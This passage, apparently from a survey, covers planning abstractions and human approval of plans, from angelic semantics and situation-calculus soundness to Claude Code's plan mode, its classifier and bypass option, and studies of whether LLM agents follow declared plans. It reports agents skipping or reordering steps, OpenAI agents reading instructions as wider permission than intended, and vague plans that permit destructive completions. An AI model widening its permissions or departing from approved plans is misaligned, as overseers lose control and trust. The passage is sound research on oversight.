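- In the navigation problems, which come from the 2008 paper, a robot crosses a grid on which horizontal and vertical moves have different costs. On certain squares it can switch the two costs.
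- In the grid manipulation problems, a robot moves objects among four tables on a 20 × 20 grid.
- The continuous version of these problems includes the exact positions of the objects and the joint angles of a robot arm.

The table gives median times in seconds for finding an optimal plan, over five random problems of each size.

| Problem | Steps in the plan | LAMA | SAHTN | AHA* | DASH-A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
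| navigation, 20 × 20 grid | 40 | – | 1.46 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| navigation, 500 × 500 grid | 1,003 | – | 71.04 | 1.74 | 2.09 |
| grid manipulation, 1 object | 38 | 1.80 | 45.73 | 3.45 | 0.64 |
| grid manipulation, 3 objects | 72 | 382.02 | 656.80 | 51.04 | 8.02 |
| grid manipulation, 4 objects | 101 | – | – | 258.14 | 21.83 |
| continuous manipulation, 3 objects | 42 | – | 17.76 | 235.28 | 28.73 |

In the navigation problems, the bounds made AHA* about 40 times as fast as SAHTN on the largest grid. Dividing these problems helped little, and DASH-A* was slightly slower because of its overhead. Dividing the problem helped much more when there were four objects to move, where DASH-A* evaluated only 3,034 descriptions compared with 218,025 for AHA*.

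Planning can be slow when the descriptions are loose. For the continuous problems, Wolfe and colleagues had only weak optimistic bounds, and AHA* took about 13 times as long as SAHTN, which used no bounds.

These experiments used only optimistic descriptions, so they measure the benefit of discarding plans early rather than the benefit of committing to them early. Wolfe and colleagues thought pessimistic descriptions might be more valuable, and expected them to speed up the search for provably near-optimal plans.

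### Robot paths and doors

AHA* finds the best plan that the hierarchy can generate, which may not be the best possible plan. For example, if no method uses the neighbour's car, AHA* will never find a plan that does, even if the car costs less than the taxi. *Admissible Abstractions for Near-optimal Task and Motion Planning* (Vega-Brown and Roy, 2018) gives two conditions under which the plan is the best of all possible plans. The cost bounds must be true, and every concrete plan that a high-level action stands for must also belong to one of its refinements. The top-level action stands for every possible plan, so under these conditions refinement never loses the best one.

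Angelic semantics has been applied to a robot that moves through continuous space. The designer divides the floor into overlapping regions, and a high-level action such as "go from region 2 to region 3" stands for every path that stays in region 2 until it ends in region 3. The straight-line distance between the places where the robot can enter and leave a region gives a lower bound on the cost. If the region is convex, the robot can follow a straight line, so the distance also gives an upper bound. If an obstacle might divide the region, there may be no finite upper bound, and the planner cannot establish that a path exists without searching for one.

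A sequence of regions can therefore come with both an existence guarantee, because a finite upper bound means that some path works, and a constraint guarantee, because the actions are defined so that every permitted path stays inside the regions. Someone who approves the sequence to keep the robot out of the kitchen can rely on it if no region overlaps the kitchen.

In a test with 10,000 sampled positions, the original angelic algorithm explored fewer positions than ordinary A* search but took 160.3 seconds, compared with 42.1 for A*. It was slower because neighbouring regions touch, so the lower bound for crossing from one to another can be zero. A plan that goes back and forth between two regions then looks as good as one that does not, and the planner keeps refining ever longer versions of it.

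The planner cannot ban such plans, because the best path sometimes leaves a region and returns. Vega-Brown and Roy's version sets them aside and reconsiders them only if later refinements show that returning might be useful. It found a path as good as the original's in 4.2 seconds and expanded 706 plans, while the original expanded 25,770. Another version, which accepts any path with up to 2.5 times the optimal cost, took 0.7 seconds and found a path only about 6 percent above the optimal cost.

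In a harder problem, doors block the robot's way and it must press a separate switch to open each one. With six doors, there are 720 possible orders for pressing the switches. The planner quickly gets a lower bound by computing the shortest network of routes that connects all the switches, which is never longer than a route that visits them in turn. Vega-Brown and Roy's algorithms were the only ones in the comparison to solve problems with more than ten doors. They handled up to 32 doors (about 40 trillion states) and found plans within a factor of two of optimal.

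### Where true descriptions come from

Geometry supplied true bounds for the robot's paths, but in many domains someone has to write the descriptions by hand or derive them from the methods. Work on deriving them automatically is more recent. *Revealing Hidden Preconditions and Effects of Compound HTN Planning Tasks* (Olz, Biundo and Bercher, 2021) formalises several kinds of preconditions and effects that a program can infer from the methods when all subtasks have a strict order. Exact inference can be hard, but the paper also defines a simplified version of the problem that is solvable in polynomial time, even with recursive methods.

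A list of individually possible effects can mislead in the same way as the description that separates money from time. "Arrives by 10:30" and "has at least $20 left" are both possible effects of travelling to the airport, but no implementation achieves both. *Can They Come Together?* (Olz and Bercher, 2023) analyses how hard it is to determine which possible effects can occur together. *An Extensive Empirical Evaluation of Inferring Preconditions and Effects of Compound Tasks* (Olz, Lodemann and colleagues, 2025) tests such inference methods experimentally.

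A planner can also derive a high-level description by dropping facts from an accurate model, as ABSTRIPS did. *Metaphysics of Planning Domain Descriptions* (Srivastava, Russell and Pinto, 2015) showed that the resulting description may be wrong under either reading of choice. In its example, a robot arm picks up a block and places it somewhere else, approaching from the left or the right.

Suppose the abstract model omits which side the arm approaches from, so the gripper may be on either side of the block after the robot places it. The angelic reading is correct because the robot chooses the side. Under the demonic reading, no plan could guarantee that the gripper ends up on the left, although the robot can always put it there.

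Suppose instead that the model omits whether the gripper is holding the block. The action "place" then either moves the block or does nothing, depending on whether the robot picked it up earlier. The angelic reading would be wrong, because a robot with an empty gripper cannot choose to move the block by placing it. The demonic reading is too cautious, because it leaves the outcome uncertain even if the robot has just picked the block up. Srivastava and colleagues call such an abstraction *non-Markovian*, because the current state in the model no longer contains enough information to predict the next one.

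They prove that this cannot happen if the abstraction keeps every fact that appears in an action's preconditions, a condition similar to the one Zilles and Holte used to exclude spurious states. Keeping all these facts is often impractical in robotics. For example, a robot unloading a dishwasher may be unable to grasp a plate because a spatula is in the way, which depends on the exact shapes and positions of the objects and the arm. Computing all the possible obstructions in advance would take too long. Srivastava and colleagues therefore mark such an effect as undetermined. The abstract model records that putting an object down may create obstructions, and a more detailed model is used to determine which ones.

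The planner then alternates between the two models. It finds a high-level plan, and a second program checks whether the robot can physically carry it out. If the robot can't, the program returns a reason, such as "the spatula blocks the plate", which the planner adds to the abstract model before it searches again. ABSTRIPS did not keep the reasons for such failures. The high-level plan may change until the check succeeds, so a person who approves it earlier may have to review a different one.

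## Agent abstraction in the situation calculus: guarantees about every implementation

In angelic semantics, the implementations of a high-level action may end in different states, as the bus and the taxi do. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories*, by Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, sets a stricter standard, under which the result must look the same at the high level whichever implementation the agent chooses. Someone who approves a high-level plan that meets this standard therefore knows that all its implementations will have the same high-level result.

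### Two theories of the same agent

The situation calculus is a logical language for reasoning about actions. A *situation* is the sequence of actions performed since the start, and a *fluent* is a fact that can change from one situation to the next. A theory of an agent specifies which facts hold at the start, when each action is possible and what it changes. The theory may leave some starting facts unspecified, and each complete way of filling them in gives a *model*.

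The framework describes one agent with a high-level theory and a low-level theory, and connects them with a *refinement mapping*. The mapping turns each high-level action into a program of low-level actions, and each high-level fact into a low-level condition. The programs may leave choices open, so a high-level action can have many implementations.

In the paper's example, an agent has to take shipment 123 from a warehouse to a café. Route A leads from the warehouse to location L2, and routes B and C lead from L2 to the café.

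| High level | Low level |
|---|---|
| take route A | take any road to L1, then any road from L1 to the destination |
| take route B | take any road to L3, then any road from L3 to the destination |
| take route C | take any road to L4, then any road from L4 to the destination |
| deliver | unload the shipment, then get a signature |
| the shipment has priority | the weather is bad or the shipment is express |
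| the shipment is delivered | it is unloaded and someone has signed for it |

In the high-level theory, priority shipments cannot take route B. The low-level theory contains the underlying rule, which forbids roads to L3 in bad weather and for express shipments, and also records which roads are closed. One high-level plan is to take route A, take route C and deliver. The agent can implement it by taking road a to L1, road b to L2, road f to L4 and road g to the café, then unloading the shipment and getting a signature.

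### Sound and complete abstractions

The test of whether the two theories match is *bisimulation*, a relation that pairs high-level situations with low-level ones. The two starting situations must form a pair, and every pair must meet three conditions:

1. The same high-level facts hold in both situations, once the mapping has translated them.
2. If a high-level action is possible, its program can run to completion, and at least one result of the program forms a pair with the result of the action.
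3. If the program can run to completion, the high-level action is possible, and every result of the program forms a pair with the result of the action.

A high-level action has only one result in a given situation, so every implementation of it ends in a situation paired with that result. Paired situations agree on all high-level facts.

The high-level theory is a *sound abstraction* if every model of the low-level theory has a bisimilar high-level model. This has three consequences for planning:

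- If the high-level theory implies that a plan works, the low-level theory implies that some implementation of it works.
- If one implementation of a plan achieves a high-level goal, so does every other implementation that runs to completion.
- After any implementation of the earlier steps, the agent can still carry out the next one. It can therefore refine the steps one at a time without backtracking between them.

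When information is incomplete, the implementation that works may differ from model to model. If the low-level theory implies that one of two roads is open but not which, each model has an implementation that works, but the agent doesn't know which one to choose.

In a *complete abstraction*, conversely, every high-level model has a bisimilar low-level model. If the low-level theory implies that some implementation of a high-level plan works, a complete high-level theory implies that the plan works. A planner can then find all such plans using only the high-level theory. If the abstraction is complete but not sound, the planner still has to check its plans at the low level, and different implementations of the same action may make different high-level facts true.

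The delivery abstraction is sound but not complete. In the low-level theory, shipment 123 is express, but the high-level theory does not specify its priority. The high-level theory therefore allows for the possibility that the shipment goes by route A and then route B, which the low-level theory rules out. This does no harm in planning, because a planner accepts only plans that the high-level theory implies will work. Adding the shipment's priority and a full list of routes to the high-level theory makes the abstraction complete as well.

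The framework can also be used to monitor what the agent is doing. If no two high-level actions share even part of an implementation, no finished implementation can continue into a longer one, and every implementation contains at least one action, then a completed series of low-level actions corresponds to only one high-level plan. For example, when the agent has taken roads a and b, a monitor can report that it has taken route A and that route B or C may come next. In HTN planning, working out which task each action belongs to can be the hard part of checking a log, and these conditions remove that ambiguity.

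### Building abstractions that pass the test

The original framework defines what a sound abstraction is but doesn't explain how to find one. Several later papers automate parts of this search. *A Syntactic Approach to Computing Complete and Sound Abstraction* (2024) computes the high-level theory from a low-level theory and a restricted kind of mapping. *An Automatic Sound and Complete Abstraction Method for Generalized Planning* (2025) covers problems with interchangeable objects, which the abstract level only has to count. Its method requires that no action change any count by more than one.

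De Giacomo, Lespérance and Mancanelli (2025), in *Situation Calculus Temporally Lifted Abstractions for Generalized Planning*, also allow goals about the order of events, and let a single abstract model stand for many concrete problems. They prove that if the agent has an abstract strategy for such a goal, at least one refinement of that strategy achieves the corresponding concrete goal.

*An Incremental Method for Synthesizing Action Theory Abstractions* (Banihashemi, Lespérance and Mancanelli, July 2026) presents a way to build an abstraction step by step. At each step, an engineer proposes a new high-level action or fact, or drops a low-level one, and the method either generates the matching theory or rejects the step with an explanation. Each step preserves soundness, so the final theory is a sound abstraction of the original. The method doesn't yet handle programs with loops or open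 choices, and the software tool is future work.

In their example, each hotel booking earns a customer 100 reward points. The engineer replaces the points balance with a single fact, "has a reward benefit", which holds for members with at least 100 points. This abstraction is sound as long as points only accumulate. It becomes unsound if an action that redeems 100 points is added, because the effect of that action depends on the exact balance, which the high level omits. Customers with 100 and 200 points look the same at the high level, but only the customer who had 200 still has the benefit after redeeming.

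According to *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories*, different implementations of the same action often lead to different high-level facts. The engineer can then split the action into several or add high-level facts that distinguish the outcomes. The paper also suggests using more abstract facts, so that the outcomes no longer differ at the high level.

Splitting an action and hiding the difference between its implementations can both make an abstraction sound, but only splitting shows the approver the choice. Suppose "has at least $20 left" is a high-level fact, and a traveller can reach the airport by bus, which leaves $45, or by taxi, which leaves $10. "Travel to the airport" is then not a sound abstraction of the two. Splitting it into "take the bus" and "take the taxi" restores soundness and lets the approver see both options. Dropping the fact about money also restores soundness,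 provided that no other high-level action depends on it, but the approver then learns nothing about the fare.

### When the approver and the chooser want different things

An existence guarantee ensures that at least one permitted implementation reaches the planner's goal. Approval also requires that the approver would accept every such implementation, unless the approver has some other reason to trust the planner's choice.

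| Property | Does it ensure that a completion exists? | What does it ensure about every completion? |
|---|---|---|
| downward refinement property (DRP) | yes, if the problem has a solution | nothing beyond the definition of a refinement |
| ordered monotonicity | no | added steps change no fact at the abstract level |
| fixed list of HTN methods | no | the listed methods generate it |
| sound abstraction | yes, if the high-level theory implies that the plan works | it agrees with the others on high-level facts after each high-level action |

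The DRP concerns only whether W is empty. Its definition includes no preferences beyond the goal, so the DRP cannot ensure that W lies within A.

Suppose the traveller has to arrive by 11:30 and wants at least $20 left, but tells the travel agency only about the deadline. Both vehicles arrive in time. The agency earns a commission on taxis, so it sends one, and she reaches the airport with $10. The bus would have met both conditions. An existence guarantee covering both would have been true, but it would not have helped her, because the agency chose the vehicle.

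A planner that is neither greedy nor hostile would still send the taxi if it minimised travel time. If it minimised cost instead, it would send the bus, and the traveller would be satisfied even though her approval had also permitted the taxi. This result would depend on the planner's objective, so she would have to check it again whenever someone changed the planner.

An approver who knows nothing about those preferences can treat the planner's choices as demonic, as if the environment made them. *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2023) extends the framework to actions whose outcomes the agent doesn't control, such as tossing a coin. It divides each high-level action into the agent's action and the environment's reaction, and requires a strategy to succeed whatever the reaction. If the traveller models the agency's choice of vehicle as a reaction, no strategy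 that leaves that choice to the agency guarantees her $20.

### More freedom, more completions

Giving the planner a new implementation can make an existence guarantee hold, since that guarantee only requires W to be non-empty, and can never make it fail. A constraint guarantee requires every member of W to be acceptable, so adding an unacceptable implementation breaks it, and no addition can restore it while an unacceptable member remains.

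The connectivity conditions, which let a planner rearrange the details between two abstract steps, therefore work against the approver's interest. This is an inference from the definitions, not a published theorem. Adding low-level actions that change only details preserves every concrete plan that completes a given abstract plan, and may allow new ones. The more freely the planner can rearrange the details, the more likely the abstract plan is to have a completion, and the more completions it admits.

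Suppose a robot has to cross from the west wing of a building to the east wing. The abstract level records only which wing the robot is in. The west wing has five rooms. The robot starts in one, the exit is in another, and one of the three rooms in between is a nursery.

| Layout of the west wing | Routes that visit no room twice | Routes through the nursery | Shut doors needed to block every route |
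|---|---|---|---|
| five rooms in a row, with start and exit at the ends | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a door between every two rooms | 16 | 11 | 4 |

If some doors are shut, the plan is far more likely to succeed when there is a door between every two rooms. But someone who approved "cross to the east wing" doesn't know whether the robot will enter the nursery. Requiring every step to be necessary doesn't rule out any of the 16 routes, because each one fails if any single step is removed.

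The row's only route goes through the nursery, so the row isn't safer, but someone with a floor plan can see this and refuse. For the better-connected wing, the approver would have to consider 16 routes or ask the planner which one it will use.

### Facts that the abstract level leaves out

Ordered monotonicity constrains every completion, but it protects only the facts at the abstract level, such as those about doors in ALPINE's hierarchies. The property can hold whether the abstract level contains only the goal or lists every door.

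Sound abstraction has the same limit. It also compares situations only at the start and end of each high-level action, so it ignores those in between. On route A, shipment 123 passes through L1 on its way to L2. The high-level language can express "the shipment is at L1", but the high-level plan shows the shipment going straight from the warehouse to L2. If L1 is a competitor's depot, the approver has to read the mapping to learn that the shipment passes through it.

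A person may even ask for an abstraction that removes a fact another person cares about. In *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*, Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance (2025) had GPT-4o write abstract versions of 35 small planning domains, each for a purpose stated in English. In one domain, a hotel room has a type, such as single or double, and a view of the ocean or the garden, and the purpose is to leave out the view. Someone who approves booking a double room in the abstract version can't control which view it has.

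GPT-4o made almost no mistakes when leaving out details such as the view, but it made more when merging alternative actions or sequences of actions. Human experts and planning software checked the results, but nobody formally verified that they were sound. The model is now old, so its error rate matters less than how it was instructed. Whoever writes the purpose decides which facts a later approver will see.

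### The refinement paradox

So far, we have judged each completion acceptable or unacceptable by itself. For some concerns, particularly secrecy, an approver also has to know how the planner chooses among individually acceptable completions.

Computer scientists faced this problem when refining software specifications into programs. A specification describes what a program may do and often leaves choices open, and refinement settles some of them. The specification must allow every run of the finished program. If no allowed run overwrites a certain file, no run of the program does either. Properties that hold of each allowed run separately therefore carry over to every refinement.

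Secrecy is different. The simplest example in *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) is an operation that may return either true (1) or false (0). Suppose the computer also stores a secret bit.

| | Output if the secret is 0 | Output if the secret is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| specification | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| program that copies the secret | 0 | 1 |
| program that always returns 0 | 0 | 0 |

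The specification allows every run of both programs. It also allows an output of 1 whatever the secret is, so an observer cannot infer the secret from that output. But the program that copies the secret reveals it every time. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) calls this the refinement paradox, and *Checking and Automating Confidentiality Theory in Isabelle/UTP* (2023) credits Jeremy Jacob with pointing it out.

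Refinement exposed the secret by removing the other possible runs that had kept it safe. Clarkson and Schneider (2010) call a property of a whole set of runs a *hyperproperty*. *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (2019) gives an example with a stack data structure that several parts of a program use at once. A scheduler cannot make a public variable always reveal a secret one when the program uses an idealised stack, whose operations each happen in a single step, but it can when the program uses a published concurrent stack that correctly refines the idealised one.

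Refinement preserves some hyperproperties. If all runs produce the same output, the remaining runs still agree after some are removed. A sound abstraction guarantees that all implementations agree on the high-level facts, and for the same reason this guarantee still holds if the planner uses only some of the implementations.

Most of this research concerns programs, but the reasoning applies to any approved plan that leaves choices to the planner. Suppose two roads from the warehouse to L1 are open, and the approver accepts either. The planner sends medicines by one road and everything else by the other. Each delivery follows the approved plan, so an auditor who checks the logs one at a time finds nothing wrong, but anyone watching the roads can tell which vans carry medicines. To prevent this, the approver has to restrict how the planner chooses, for example by requiring it to ignore what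 each van carries.

Some stricter kinds of refinement exclude such choices. Carroll Morgan's version permits only refinements that preserve an observer's ignorance. *On Strong Observational Refinement and Forward Simulation* (2021) describes one by Attiya and Enea that preserves all hyperproperties, even if an adversary controls the scheduling. These versions are harder to satisfy, and choosing the right one is difficult when several programs run at once. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) gives an example of a refinement that leaks information but passes an earlier test for preserving security.

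### What it costs to name the omitted facts

A natural reply is that approvers can protect themselves by adding the facts they care about to the abstract level. For example, the traveller can tell the agency that she wants $20 left over, and the building's manager can tell the robot to keep out of the nursery.

This often works, and well-connected details then help. If the manager bars the robot from the nursery, 5 of the 16 routes remain in the wing with a door between every two rooms, but no route remains in the row. An explicit ban lets the approver have both guarantees, because the remaining choice of route affects only facts that nobody has named.

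The right fact to add may not be obvious, however. The manager needs one about the robot's past, such as "the robot has been in the nursery". Adding "the robot is in the nursery" would not reveal a visit, because that is false by the time the robot reaches the east wing, whichever route it took. Whether the robot has been in the nursery depends on the route, so a sound abstraction has to split the crossing into two actions, one that goes through the nursery and one that avoids it.

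Each further detail on which implementations differ may require splitting the action again. With ten independent yes-or-no details, there could be 2^10 = 1,024 versions of a single action, and the abstract plan would be little easier to read than the concrete one. The extra facts also enlarge the abstract problem that the planner must solve.

Stating a limit is usually easier than describing every outcome. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* reports work on supervisors that enforce constraints on an agent while leaving it as much freedom as possible. A manager could use one to ban visits to the nursery without choosing the agent's route. But the manager has to state the constraint in the high-level language, so someone must first add the nursery to that language. A new constraint may also make an approved plan impossible to complete, as the 100-step limit did with the lever plan.

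The approver also has to think of the fact in advance. The traveller knows she cares about money, but may not realise she cares about the driver's route until the taxi stops to pick up a stranger.

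## Plans written in natural language by language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as editing a file or running a command, and reads the result of each one before choosing the next. Many agents can write a plan in ordinary English and wait for a person to approve it. Like a high-level action, each sentence of the plan stands for many possible actions, but nobody has defined which ones.

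### Approving a plan in Claude Code

Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, has a plan mode, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* documents. The agent reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes a plan, while the software blocks edits. The user then sees the text of the plan, can change it in an editor, and has three main options:

- approve the plan and continue in auto mode, in which a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions and the user sees few prompts
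- approve the plan and review each edit individually
- keep planning and explain what to change

Approving a plan ends plan mode and switches the session to the permission mode the user chose. That mode applies the same permission rules whether or not the session had a plan. In auto mode, a classifier blocks actions that go beyond the user's request, involve infrastructure it doesn't recognise, or seem to result from hostile text the agent has read. Anthropic describes no check that compares the agent's actions with the steps of the approved plan. The plan influences the agent only as text the model has read.

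The software therefore restricts the agent most tightly before approval. However, if the user started the session with the option to bypass permissions, any edit the agent attempts will go through, even though its instructions still forbid editing. Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* describes a similar arrangement in another product, with read-only planning followed by review and approval.

Reviewing every edit after approving a plan gives the user more control in principle. But according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, which suggests that the review can become a habit. Most of those prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. In Anthropic's tests, auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure, though the company warns against relying on it for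 sensitive operations.

### Sixty-four ways to carry out three lines

Suppose an agent proposes the following plan for a company's website, and the user approves it:

1. Clean up old files.
2. Run the tests.
3. Deploy.

Deploying software means releasing it to the computers where people will use it. The table lists four ways to carry out each line.

| Clean up old files | Run the tests | Deploy |
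|---|---|---|
| delete temporary files from the build folder | run every test on a copy of the data; all pass | update a private staging server |
| delete every file that nobody has changed for a year, including the only copies of some invoices | run only the tests for the latest change; all pass | update the live site |
| move old reports to an archive | run every test; two fail; continue anyway | update the live site and restructure its database |
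| delete the oldest tests | run every test on the live customer database, which fills with false orders; all pass | publish the code for anyone to download |

Choosing one entry from each column gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 sequences, and all of them fit the plan's wording. One deletes some temporary files, passes every test and updates a server that no customer uses. Another destroys the invoices, fails two tests and updates the live site. The plan tells the agent to run the tests but doesn't require them to pass.

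Auto mode would probably stop some of these sequences, because its classifier by default blocks deploying to live systems, irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, and deleting tests that guard security. These limits come from a general list, so they would apply whatever plan the user had approved. They can also block a step the user wanted, so someone who did mean "update the live site" may have to approve that step again by hand.

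### What the classical guarantees depend on

Guarantees such as ordered monotonicity and sound abstraction depend on four things that the three-line plan lacks: a fixed vocabulary of facts, true preconditions and effects for every step, a closed list of permitted expansions, and a way to check that the execution matches the plan.

Ordered monotonicity protects the facts at the abstract level, so someone first has to list them. The word "old" doesn't identify a specific fact, because an old file could be one that nobody has changed recently, one that nobody has opened, or one that the program no longer uses. The plan also doesn't specify whether every step must leave "the invoices exist" unchanged.

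A STRIPS operator for deployment would specify whether the tests must pass first and what deployment changes. The agent instead relies on what the model learned in training and has read in the project. Its expectations may well be accurate, but there is no description that a person or program could use to prove that the three steps can run in order.

The agent also isn't limited to a list of methods. With a command line, it can write a new program to carry out any line of its plan. Even task insertion is more restrictive, because the inserted steps come from a fixed set of actions.

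Whether a log of actions fits a natural-language plan such as "clean up old files" depends on how the reader interprets the words. No definition specifies which action sequences are refinements of the plan, so the downward refinement property is neither true nor false of it. Whether a log fits an HTN plan, by contrast, has a definite answer, though finding it can take a long time.

### Whether agents follow their plans

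In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents follow their plans in practice, using three open models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. Each model wrote a plan for a task and then acted in a ReAct loop, a common design in which the model reasons briefly, takes one action and reads the result. The plan stayed in the model's context, but nothing forced the model to follow it.

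A program then matched the steps of each plan to the agent's actions. A run counted as following the plan if every step the program could score appeared in the right order, even with other actions in between. The tasks came from four standard test sets: household chores in a text simulation (ALFWorld), two sets of tasks on websites (Mind2Web and WebArena), and real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified). The table gives the percentage of runs that followed the plan, from the lowest of the three models to the highest.

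| Tasks | All plans | Plans of 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27 | 37–50 | 5–21 | 0–1 |
| Mind2Web | 28–45 | 25–39 | 13–31 | 9–13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25 | 13–26 | 4–16 | 6–21 |
| WebArena | 42–68 | 59–69 | 40–64 | 18–52 |

Except on WebArena, most runs skipped or reordered at least one step, and agents generally followed longer plans less closely. The exact figures are uncertain because matching a log to a plan is difficult. For 100 of the ALFWorld runs, two people with the plan and the full log independently judged whether the agent had followed its plan. Their agreement was only 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the program agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

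Oota and colleagues also tested software that enforces the order of the steps by passing them to the model one at a time. With hierarchical plans, which divide a task into subgoals, DeepSeek-V4 solved 84 percent of the ALFWorld tasks, compared with 48 percent when the plan was only text. On the software bugs, its success rose from 36 to 44 percent. Even with the order enforced, DeepSeek-V4 completed the whole hierarchical plan in only 37 percent of the ALFWorld tasks, so it must often have solved the task before finishing the plan. If someone approves such a plan because its last step is to back up the data, the agent might never reach that step.

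A larger experiment tested plans that the agents had not written themselves. In Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, the plan was a standard one for fixing bugs: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch. The paper covers 21,120 runs of a coding agent called SWE-agent with four models, and describes the plan as "advisory and without enforcement". Its compliance score is

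compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of the plan's phases that appear in the run. Order is the share that first appear in the right sequence. Fidelity is the number of phases in the plan divided by the number of distinct phases across the plan and the run. An agent that finds the code, patches it and stops has a coverage of 0.5, an order of 0.5 and a fidelity of 1, so its score is 0.63.

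The score measures how much of the plan an agent carried out, but provides little information about what else it did. Suppose an agent completes all four phases in order and then takes one further kind of action. Its fidelity is 4/5 and its score is 0.93, whether it requested a review of the patch or deleted the invoices. Oota and colleagues' program likewise allows any actions between the steps. Even perfect adherence on either measure would not guarantee that the agent satisfied constraints.

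Compliance can also be high when the plan has little influence. Without any plan, the coding model Devstral-small still went through the standard phases in most runs, presumably because it had learned that workflow in training. When the plan left out reproducing the bug, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often reproduced it anyway. When the plan put the patch before the reproduction, Devstral-small tended to keep its usual order. So if someone edits an agent's plan before approving it, the agent may still do what it would have done without the edit.

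Repeating the standard plan every five steps helped all four models fix more bugs, but only DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan noticeably better. Liu and colleagues don't recommend strict compliance as a goal, because each model fixed some bugs only without a plan. Repeated runs to exclude chance left between 4 and 16 such bugs per model. With the plan, the agent tried to reproduce the bug as instructed, wrote a faulty test, and then kept changing the patch to satisfy that test.

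Another approach is to have a language model score how well an agent adheres to its plan. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* describes a judge that checks whether the four actions after each plan adhere to it, and counts a skipped step as a failure even if the result is good. Liu and colleagues object that such scoring is expensive and may be unstable.

### Whether models can tell that a plan will work

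An agent might also check its own plan before asking for approval, but a general impression of the plan's quality is a poor guide to whether the agent will succeed. Oota and colleagues had a model rate plans for ALFWorld tasks from 0 to 3, and the correlation between a plan's rating and the agent's success was never above 0.18.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) used a stricter test. It described 50 planning tasks in English but kept a hidden version of each in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard file format for STRIPS-style problems. A program could therefore determine whether each action was possible and whether any plan existed. Ten of the tasks had no solution. In one, the planner had to deliver packages in a city whose only truck was missing.

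The models recognised that the impossible tasks were impossible in only 32 of 360 attempts. They wrongly declared a solvable task impossible once in 1,440 attempts. Depending on the prompting method, between 46 and 64 percent of the complete plans they wrote for solvable tasks contained an action whose preconditions were not met.

In some runs, a second copy of the model reviewed every proposed action and could reject it. This made almost no difference. An impossible action ended 66 percent of the runs on solvable tasks with the reviewer and 67 percent without it. The reviewer saw only what the agent had seen and could not inspect the current state.

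The models in this test were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and their smaller versions, none of which were trained to reason at length. Newer models plan far better. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new PDDL tasks, some with hundreds of blocks to stack. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best conventional planner solved 234. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 when meaningless strings replaced all the names, so it was not relying mainly on familiar words.

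These results greatly weaken the claim that language models cannot plan. They don't give an approver an existence guarantee, since even Gemini 3.1 Pro left 115 tasks unsolved. Corrêa and colleagues used a separate program to check every plan, because a language model may return one that doesn't work. The tasks also came with exact preconditions and effects, which "clean up old files" lacks.

Training a model specifically to check plans may help in some domains. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* reports that, in two domains, small models trained on plans of up to 100 actions could also check plans of up to 200. But in a STRIPS version of one of those domains, they did worse as the plans got longer.

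### The case for relying on the model's judgement

A capable model can infer limits that no formal plan includes. If it finds invoices among the old files, it may leave them alone because it knows companies have to keep them, even if nobody has listed them as protected.

OpenAI has adopted this view in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. The October 2026 version treats instructions as signals of what people value. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models should use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection covers how models should use earlier conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. A model following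 this standard would consider why the user wanted the old files gone before deciding which to delete.

According to OpenAI, its current models don't yet fully meet the aim described in the Spec, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Mowshowitz objects that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the new examples, so these examples teach little about hard cases. An agent faces a hard case if, for example, two unrelated tests fail while customers are waiting for an urgent repair. An agent's inferences can widen a permission as well as narrow it. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had read routine instructions as giving them wider permission than anyone had intended.

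Another argument is that high measured reliability may matter more than proof. A formal guarantee is only as reliable as the description it is based on. If one formal description in 100 omits an important effect, and an agent does something unacceptable in one run in 1,000, the agent is the safer choice even without a proof.

This comparison requires knowing how often agents do something the approver would have refused, but the experiments above mostly measure whether agents complete their steps or reach their goals. The rate would also have to hold for the user's own tasks, and whether it is acceptable depends on the kind of action. If a company's agents carry out 20,000 plans a day, one failure in 1,000 means 20 failures a day. That may be tolerable if each failure deletes temporary files that the software can rebuild, but not if it deletes the only copies of invoices. It is therefore reasonable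 to rely on the model's judgement for actions that people can undo and to enforce limits on the few that they cannot.

### Translating the plan into a formal language

One way to restore the classical guarantees is to have a language model translate the request into PDDL. A conventional planner or the model itself then writes a concrete plan, and a program called a validator simulates it. The validator in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) tests that the actions can run and reach the goal, and also rejects any plan with a malformed line.

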